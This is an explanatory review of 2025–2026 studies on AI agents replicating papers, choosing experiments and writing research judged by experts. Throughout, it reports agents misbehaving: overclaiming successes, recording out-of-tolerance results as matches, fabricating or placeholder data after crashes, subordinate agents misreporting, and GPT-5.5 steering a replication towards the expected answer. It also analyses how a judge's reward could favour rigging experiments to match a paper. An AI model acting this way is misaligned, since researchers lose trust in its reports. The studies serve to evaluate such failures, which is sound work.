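Salunkhe and colleagues took a simpler approach with newer papers, 100 of them presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For each paper, they picked the experiment that takes the least compute while still supporting the central claim, and fixed in advance the number an agent had to reach and the tolerance. For example, one paper claims 79.42% accuracy for a way of adapting an image model, and the agent has to get that figure, within tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. A second language model traces each number to the run that produced it, and gives zero if the agent copied it from the paper. Its judgments of success agreed with human graders' at an F1 of 0.82.

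How often agents succeeded depended on what the paper's researchers had released.

| Released with the paper | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the method from the paper's description | 15% |

The 41% is surprisingly low, because recent models have almost reached the top score on CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which agents rerun released code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, whereas Salunkhe and colleagues left agents to install and repair everything themselves. Most failures had little to do with a shortage of computing power. Across 400 attempts by four models, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 processor-hours available. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method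 without checking any of it against the paper's numbers, the kind of check a programmer makes with a test.

The agents were also unreliable judges of their own work. They claimed 128 successes, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and got credit for 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and got credit for 27. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have people repeat the experiments on the same machines, so they can't say how many of these misses were due to the agent, an unlucky seed or an error in the paper. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the success rates don't show the best that AI could do in 2026.

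Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, got much higher success rates by making the agent keep records. Their software requires the agent to list a paper's claims as targets and, for each target, to produce a result, a record of the run, links to the code and to the passages that justify it, a comparison with the paper, and an entry in a final report. A separate program marks a target as matched only if all of these are present. GPT-5.4 worked through four papers three times each, without the original code, and matched all 158 targets it had listed.

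However, the agent wrote both the list of targets and the rule for accepting each result. It divided one paper into 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis therefore applied their own fixed thresholds to 39 numerical results, and two fell outside them. One of the two had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, but the agent had recorded it as a match. Getting 37 of 39 within the thresholds is a good result, but three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017, so the model may have learned from other people's implementations during training.

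A much larger exercise took place in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face and AlphaXiv invited volunteers to use coding agents to reproduce that year's ICML papers. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, instructs them to identify each paper's claims and log an attempt at each one. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a full reproduction of 266 of them (12%). In 23%, it found at least one claim that an attempt had falsified or contested, and on 242 papers different teams got conflicting results. Difficulties included missing materials and small-scale tests, so a contested claim isn't necessarily false. Still, a paper's published result is clearly less certain than the expected output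 of a sorting function.

Similar tests now exist outside machine learning. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), an agent receives a scientific paper and the simulator used in the paper's field, and has to support a claim with evidence that somebody else can rerun.

### Grading the manuscript instead of the experiment

Some AI systems go beyond repeating experiments and write a whole research paper. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these. It reduced eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers to their hypotheses, experiments, measures and findings, and gave each system its own version of that input. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Experts then wrote three reviews of each accepted manuscript, and 59% of these reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

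The AI and human reviewers' overall ratings correlated at only 0.29, which was not statistically significant with 10 papers. Their ratings correlated more strongly for soundness (0.77) and importance of the contribution (0.84), so an AI reviewer may be useful for a first screening.

CycleResearcher, which runs no experiments, had the lowest rate of fabricated or unsupported claims, 33%. Experts also rated it slightly higher than the other systems. Despite its name, MLReplicate does not check whether a manuscript's results hold up, as Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers only read the manuscripts, so a system can do well without running any experiments. The underlying models, mostly GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old by 2026, so the fabrication rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the check has the same weakness whichever model is used.

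### Faraday and the Replica tasks

In August 2026, researchers at the company Inherent used replication to train a model as well as to test it. Their paper, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), describes Replica, a set of tasks built from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and in sciences that use AI. A program removed the figures that show results, and the researchers discarded faulty tasks by hand, which left 310. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure missing and has to run an experiment that regenerates it. The agent has an hour and a seventh of an H200 processor. If the original experiment is too large, the agent must design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

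Replica has no test suite, so language models determine the reward. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the paper with the original figure removed and writes a rubric with five criteria: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, whether the agent used its computing resources well, and whether it acted honestly. GPT-5.5 then spends ten minutes examining the agent's files, the log of its work and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.

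The researchers used this reward to train Faraday, which began as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday can direct a much larger model, GPT-5.5, to write code. It makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces the better ones, as it does with rewards from a test suite. The judge scores every attempt three times to reduce noise. It also estimates how much each step contributed, so that unproductive tuning doesn't get the same credit as a decision that saved the experiment.

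Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 science tasks, which were outside its training. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. Its advantage came from the training, since the original Qwen model, with the same access to GPT-5.5, did worst of all the agents. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds hardly improved its score.

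One task was to replicate a 2002 paper in which a small network learns to produce a regular rhythm. The network failed to learn at first, and the coding model that Faraday was directing tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting values that pushed the network towards the right answer, then picked a point in training when the output looked correct.

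The result suggests that past research can serve as a reward signal, so developers could train models to do part of research the way they train them to code. A finished paper supplies a question, a method and an answer, and language models can turn these into a task and a grading scheme without weeks of expert work. Salunkhe and colleagues drew their papers from a collection of 3,414 from one conference, which would yield more than 10,000 tasks at Replica's average of about three figures per paper. Each verdict takes far more computing than running a test suite, but the amount is feasible. Faraday's training took at least 461 steps of 80 attempts, or about 37,000 attempts. If each attempt lasted an hour and seven shared a processor, that is about 5,300 processor-hours, not counting the use of GPT-5.5.

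### How far the reward can be trusted

The headline comparison used the same judge that trained Faraday, so Faraday had learned to satisfy it, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not. Only the human studies are independent evidence, and they give weaker support. Twenty people with doctorates, or working towards them, ranked attempts from best to worst. The agreement figures that Falck and colleagues report imply that the judge and a person would put two randomly chosen attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two people agreed about 65% of the time, and the judge agreed with itself about 83% of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks on which two versions of their judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Still, the judge agrees with itself much more often than with people, and averaging three of its verdicts can't remove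 a bias that all three share. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and Faraday's coding tool, so when judging it may miss the same bugs it missed when coding.

In a second study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But the study only included cases where the judge already strongly favoured Faraday, and Falck and colleagues say it can't show which agent people prefer on average.

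Another difficulty is that the first two criteria reward agreement with the paper, even when the paper is wrong. If a claim is false, an honest agent that runs the experiment perfectly will get a figure that contradicts the paper. It scores 0 on those two criteria and 1 on each of the other three, for an overall score of 0.6. A second agent adjusts its experiment until the figure matches the paper. It scores 1 on the first two criteria and, if the judge is only half convinced by the rest, 0.5 on each of the others, for an overall score of 0.7. Training would then reinforce the second agent's behaviour, unless the judge caught the adjustment and gave that agent the lower score. Developers could also add claims that careful replications have refuted, and reward agents for correctly judging whether each claim holds.

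Some apparent skill at replication may also be memory. Every agent that Falck and colleagues tested did worse on more recent papers, perhaps because its training data contained less about them, though newer papers also tend to need more computing. The experiments were also limited in size. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours on eight processors, and Faraday did better on five. In the RECLAIM study, one of the 48 attempts at the experiments that needed the most computing succeeded, and even those experiments needed at most 96 processor-hours.

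A replicator also never has to decide whether a question is worth asking. *NatureBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks built on papers mostly aim to reproduce or rediscover known findings. The papers are a selected group, since researchers seldom publish ideas that failed, and Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers.

Falck and colleagues argue that replication is still a first step towards original work, because an agent has to fill in whatever the paper leaves out, and many human researchers start by replicating papers. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on existing tasks, with a different dataset or claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, although nobody had compared the judge's verdicts on such tasks with human ones. Faraday had to design experiments that no paper had described, but Claude Opus 4.8 had already chosen what those experiments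 should test.

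## Choosing which experiment to run

People who replicate a paper start with a question someone else chose. Original research also requires research taste, the skill of choosing well when no test can show which choice is right.

Choosing which experiment to run involves both choosing a problem and designing experiments for it. Choosing a problem means deciding, for example, whether to spend the next six months on optimisers or on training data. Designing experiments means deciding what to try on a given problem, when to abandon a run and what to conclude from a disappointing result. Experiment design is much easier to check than the choice of problem, because a given problem can have a score.

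### How good choices save computing power

Suppose that 5 of every 100 ideas for improving a training method work. A laboratory that tests all of them runs 20 experiments for each success. If a researcher first sorts the ideas, keeping 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, the laboratory runs 42 experiments and gets 4 successes. Even this fairly poor judgement nearly halves the number of experiments per success, from 20 to 10.5, although the laboratory loses one good idea. Sorting is unnecessary if a test takes a second, because the laboratory can test everything.

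Judgement can also save computing while experiments are running. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast from early loss curves which of several training runs would finish best. The paper reports that continuing only the run GPT-5.6 Sol picked used 33% to 43% less training budget than keeping whichever runs were ahead, and the chosen run still finished close to the best one. The tests replayed recorded runs, so the model could only choose among runs that somebody had already decided to train.

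*TasteVal* defines taste as this kind of saving. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Every model and person works with the same coding agent. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Experiments run one at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean a laboratory could do the same work with half the processors.

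Twenty-four experts attempted the eight tasks, at least two per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while OpenAI's o1 had 0.07. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so most of the recent acceleration comes from reaching a good result sooner.

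The humans who did best also handled random variation better than Claude Fable 5.1. They measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

On four tasks, the researchers hid the score and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 mostly took its test questions from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so they might have lost as much without it. Still, it is plausible that a model's multiplier roughly halves without a clean score, and researchers at a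 laboratory often have to work without one.

### Asking experts which proposal is better

*TasteVal* gives every participant the problem to work on. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgement about which projects are worth doing. It relies on the preferences of AI safety researchers because much of that field has no agreed score. A model sees two research proposals and has to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

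The proposals were developed from 93 that people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have motivated it, and 45 questions remained after filtering. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and further rounds of automated selection, with some human feedback, reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total. The selection partly favored similarity to the human proposals, which raised quality in the researchers' opinion but made the ideas less novel.

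Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the results. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored every proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair, where guessing would give 50%:

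| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It helped only when the researcher was confident afterwards, and the 68% agreement in those cases comes from just 65 comparisons. Averaging the partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something.

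To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to 10 pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answer on 77% of them, which is the benchmark's estimate of human performance.

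The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above the range that guessing would usually produce. This is weak evidence that it did better than guessing, because if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. The evidence is a little stronger because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased.

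The models failed partly because they often preferred the proposal that answered the question most directly. Both they and the researchers had been told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals did so adequately. When both proposals came from the same question, hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. When asked which proposal was more novel, the models gave answers that tracked the researchers' preferences fairly well but had almost no relation to the models' own preferences.

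In an earlier blind trial, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which people had chosen from a set of 40, in the fellowship's real selection meeting. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

### What disappears with the contested pairs

The filter removes real disagreements as well as careless errors. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. About a third came from misreading a proposal, confusing text or not knowing earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A good benchmark should drop the first kind, but the other two are what people usually mean by differences in taste.

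An experiment may be most worth running when experts disagree about its result. A yes-or-no experiment yields one bit of information on average if it has an even chance of success, but only 0.29 bits if it is 95% likely to succeed. Researchers who disagree about whether a technique generalises can settle the question by trying it. If they all correctly expect the same result, they learn little from the trial.

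The two-point gap also makes the remaining choices easier. In the full dataset, 72% of the scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals had similar scores. A laboratory that has already thrown out its weak ideas has to choose among similar ones, and the experts barely agreed on those. The 77% therefore measures how well people recognise a clear difference in quality. It doesn't show that people would beat models on the harder choices, where there is little human consensus for a model to match.

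Even after filtering, the majority of the other researchers disagreed with the official answer on 16 of the 92 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, so a model's score partly measures how well it matches that person.

### Counting later citations

Using citations avoids the problem of finding experts who agree, because other scientists have already judged the work. TastyBench, a small benchmark from 2025, used citation velocity as its proxy metric. This is the number of citations a paper gains per month, estimated from its first 15 months. The benchmark used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, and a second model repeatedly judged which of two ideas was better. TastyBench then compared the judge's overall ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

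Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting citations, and summaries of 300 to 400 words hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking when it saw each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often contain hints about the results. No people attempted the task, so it's unclear from these results whether models are worse at it than researchers.

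Training seems to improve models' judgement of research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train a model to judge papers, and reports that its skill carried over to papers from later years and to fields outside its training. The gains remained when the compared papers matched in authors, institution, date and topic, so the model is less likely to have only learned to recognise famous laboratories.

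Citations still measure how much other people used or noticed a paper, while a laboratory wants to know whether an idea will improve its next model. A careful experiment that stops ten teams from wasting computing on a bad method may get few citations, and an unpublished idea gets none.

### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct check is to run the proposed experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to carry out research ideas about prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. The experts, who didn't know whether their idea came from a person or the model, spent about 100 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who also didn't know the source then scored the projects from 1 to 10, using nearly the same criteria that earlier reviewers had applied to the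 ideas alone.

| Average score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before execution | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall, after execution | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Effectiveness, before execution | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.13 | 4.78 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas before execution, but the AI ideas' scores then fell far more. The AI ideas finished behind, though the gap wasn't statistically significant when each project counted once, so the study shows that their early lead was misleading but not that the human ideas were better. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see if it improved only slightly on a basic prompt or if a comparison was missing. In six of the AI projects, the people carrying out the idea also replaced an expensive evaluation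 by human experts with automatic scoring, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusion.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This is a serious problem for any test of taste based on expert preferences, because if experts can't tell in advance which ideas will work, a model can match them perfectly and still be bad at choosing experiments. However, Si and colleagues studied prompting ideas and a model from 2024, and experts may do better in areas where they have seen more results.

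*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models at a much smaller scale. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, both as a single agent and as a team of agents. Each time, they proposed five cheap experiments, set a success threshold for each, estimated the probability of passing it and ranked the five. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments. Three models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new.

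The models' top choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment a model had written first did about as well, because models tended to write obvious follow-ups first and then rank them highly. Their top choices also passed their thresholds more often than their last choices (47% against 29%), so the models leaned towards experiments with a likely outcome, which are often the least informative.

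Passing is a poor measure of a good experiment because it depends on the threshold chosen. Four attempts tested the same claim, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three passed because they required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the other failed because it required 8. Kanke also had no human baseline, and its judges were models that had seen the results, so even the value of a completed experiment was a matter of opinion.

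### Judging the next step with hindsight

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far AI has taken over the company's own research and engineering, describes a test using sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. For each one, it showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what the model would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

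Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. Because of that selection, the scores don't show that a researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's, as a blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, concluded from similar figures. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If that 20% held for Mythos Preview, it would match researchers overall only if they had gone wrong in about 68% of their decisions. The improvement between the two models is better evidence than either score, since both faced the same moments.

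Judging with hindsight is also less reliable than it seems. The judge could see where the researcher's step led, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to imagine its result. A suggestion can also look wise because the judge knows the answer, even if the work available at the time gave no good reason for it. The judge and the models it judged were all versions of Claude, which may share preferences. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by running the suggested steps.

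### Whether recorded results can teach taste

Models could learn research taste from records of past experiments, because machine learning produces an enormous number of them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time on its test set and 63.6% of the time on new, unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, each with a measured winner. Developers can train on such pairs without asking experts what they prefer.

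*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 recorded experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours on H100 processors. Access to past records made models better at ranking untried changes and helped agents that could choose only a limited number of experiments. The agents' best improvement was 15.8% larger with records from the same research setting and 11.6% larger with records from other settings, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit carried over. At the $2.50 an hour that *TasteVal* assumes, the experiments would have cost about $430,000, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A large laboratory probably has far more records than the paper used.

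*TasteVal* also tested how well models predict scores, using 1,173 experiments from its own runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that each experiment will score the same as the one before it and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Progress has been steady, but much slower than the recent growth in the compute multiplier.

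The opposing view is that taste, which researchers acquire by watching experiments, loses value as models, hardware and training methods change. For example, an adviser that had learned only from short training runs would recommend Muon for long ones, where two other optimisers did better. The fall from 77% to 63.6% on unpublished projects fits this view, although those projects may have been harder to tell apart, or the system may already have known some of the published results.

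Problem choice also has a weaker training signal than experiment design. The blog post on taste says that, before reading Anthropic's essay, its writer suspected the internet had few examples of such decisions and no reliable reward for making them well. Leaderboards record which of two methods won, but not whether the benchmark was worth working on.

Both views can be partly right, since models might learn taste from records and still need new records each time the field changes. In that case, a laboratory would have to use experiment compute to keep its AI researchers' judgement current as well as to test their ideas. Better taste would reduce the need for experiments but not remove it.

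## Open-ended research judged by experts

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a research proposal, because the judge can look at the results and ask whether they support the claims, instead of guessing how the experiments will turn out. Machine learning researchers submit their papers to conferences, where a few anonymous reviewers score each one and a senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. Peer review is the usual way to check research that has no automatic score, and the organisers of one leading conference have twice measured how often repeat reviews of the same paper agree.

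### The same paper before two committees

In 2014, the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know that another committee had a copy.

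| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the 2021 conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 23.0% disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

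Agreement was lowest on the best papers. The two committees in 2021 picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's most prominent slots, and only 3 were on both lists. Peer review would therefore be least reliable for a laboratory trying to pick out its few best ideas.

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's leniency and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variance was 1.28 for quality and 1.27 for particular opinion. Once the chairs had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the disagreeing committees what had happened. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Some committees had also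 missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other committee found. More careful reviewing would fix those cases, but not disagreements about whether a result matters.

Agreement wouldn't prove that the decisions were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They used citations seven years later as an outside check on the review scores. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was only 0.05. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens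 any correlation.

More recent evidence is indirect. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) simulates pairs of committees using a statistical model built from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. For the 2021 experiment, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, so the true figures for ICLR are probably somewhat higher than the simulated ones.

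### AI-written papers in blind review

Some developers of AI research systems have submitted their systems' papers to peer review. The company Sakana built AI Scientist-v2, which comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes a paper without starting from a code template. The title of *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) calls its work "workshop-level" discovery. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, and usually accepts less finished work. Kirgis and colleagues report that three of the system's manuscripts went to anonymous reviewers at an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

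Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted its paper in 2025, according to Intology. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers' objections. The paper's topic, an automated method of jailbreaking language models, also has a natural score, which is how often an attack succeeds.

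An acceptance is weak evidence unless readers know how many attempts were made. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten papers, each with that chance, would get at least one accepted 80% of the time. Very poor papers would do worse, because many of the rejected papers in the experiment were borderline. Still, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, generating papers costs little, and a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Sakana's result is more informative than an acceptance alone because outsiders know that it was one of three submissions, but a full success rate would also count any manuscripts that people discarded before submission.

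*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of 24 systems that do research, most of them built on language models, cautions that a reported result may be the best of many attempts, chosen afterwards. Outsiders often can't reconstruct the unreported attempts. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### Language models as reviewers

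Expert reviewers are scarce, so *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as judges instead. Its research tasks come from the descriptions of 201 workshops at leading conferences. For each task, an agent proposes an idea, writes a detailed plan, runs experiments and writes a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score each stage from 1 to 10, and the final score is their average.

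The judges rated the agents' ideas highly, at about 8 overall. The agents attempted complete papers for only ten of the tasks, and these averaged between 3.75 and 4.70 depending on the model, well below the acceptance threshold of 6. Low soundness scores brought the averages down. In eight of the ten tasks, the coding agent reported results from invented or placeholder data, often after an experiment crashed, even though its instructions prohibited fabrication. The models date from 2025, and each paper cost only one to three dollars to produce, so the fabrication rate is weak evidence of how often a well-funded agent would fabricate results today.

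Chen and colleagues checked the judges by having ten experienced reviewers score the papers, with two reviewers per paper. The gap between a judge's score and a reviewer's was not significantly larger than the gap between two reviewers' scores. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, and human reviewers often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

The two judges also disagreed about which system was better. Chen and colleagues ran AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks as their own agent. Gemini gave AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and the other agent 2.2, while Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7. Averaging the two judges' scores gives 4.25 and 3.95, which hides the disagreement. Claude hardly distinguished between research proposals, giving an overall score of exactly 8 to all 201 written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to all of o4-mini's.

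The judges were more useful on questions of fact. They could inspect an agent's code and logs, while the human reviewers mostly read the paper, and the judges caught more of the fabricated results. A judge can check whether a number came from a real run even when the research as a whole has no score.

### Grading by the people who did the research

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test with better-informed judges, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question from a paper that hasn't been published yet, then ask the paper's own researchers to review the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the judges have already spent months on the same question.

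They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, studies whether someone can split a language model's personality into separate traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The TabPFN paper, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that predict the labels of new rows from a table of labelled examples. These models can become less accurate when the new data differ from the examples, and nobody notices until the true labels arrive. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

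Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It got $3,000 of credits for the model, separate credits for graphics processors, full control of a computer and internet access. The organisers extended the time limit from five days to six after both agents handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". Staff also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help specific to either question.

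One researcher from each paper then filled in the standard NeurIPS review form.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it behave badly in general, but the Personas agent found that training it only on the style of such answers didn't. Its reviewer considered this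 result interesting.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who described likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Seven expected selective reporting, but a search of the logs and code found no significant deception. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results in five instances, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

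### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems in the logs, including poor judgement about what a strong paper needs. The TabPFN agent tested its ideas mostly on artificially altered tables. Its detector scored 0.76 on those tables but only 0.60 on real changes in data (guessing scores 0.5). The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Its reviewer, David Africa, called this measure "potentially circular", since the training could raise the count without giving anyone real control over the trait.

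The agents also lacked creativity after their first ideas failed. They mostly made smaller claims rather than redesigning a weak experiment or asking the question differently. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

The agents also didn't start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind was possible. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. This may be partly because each agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had failed. But a person with that much time left would probably have tried something else.

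The fourth problem was poor awareness of time and money. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer had rejected the project again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from human writing how long work takes.

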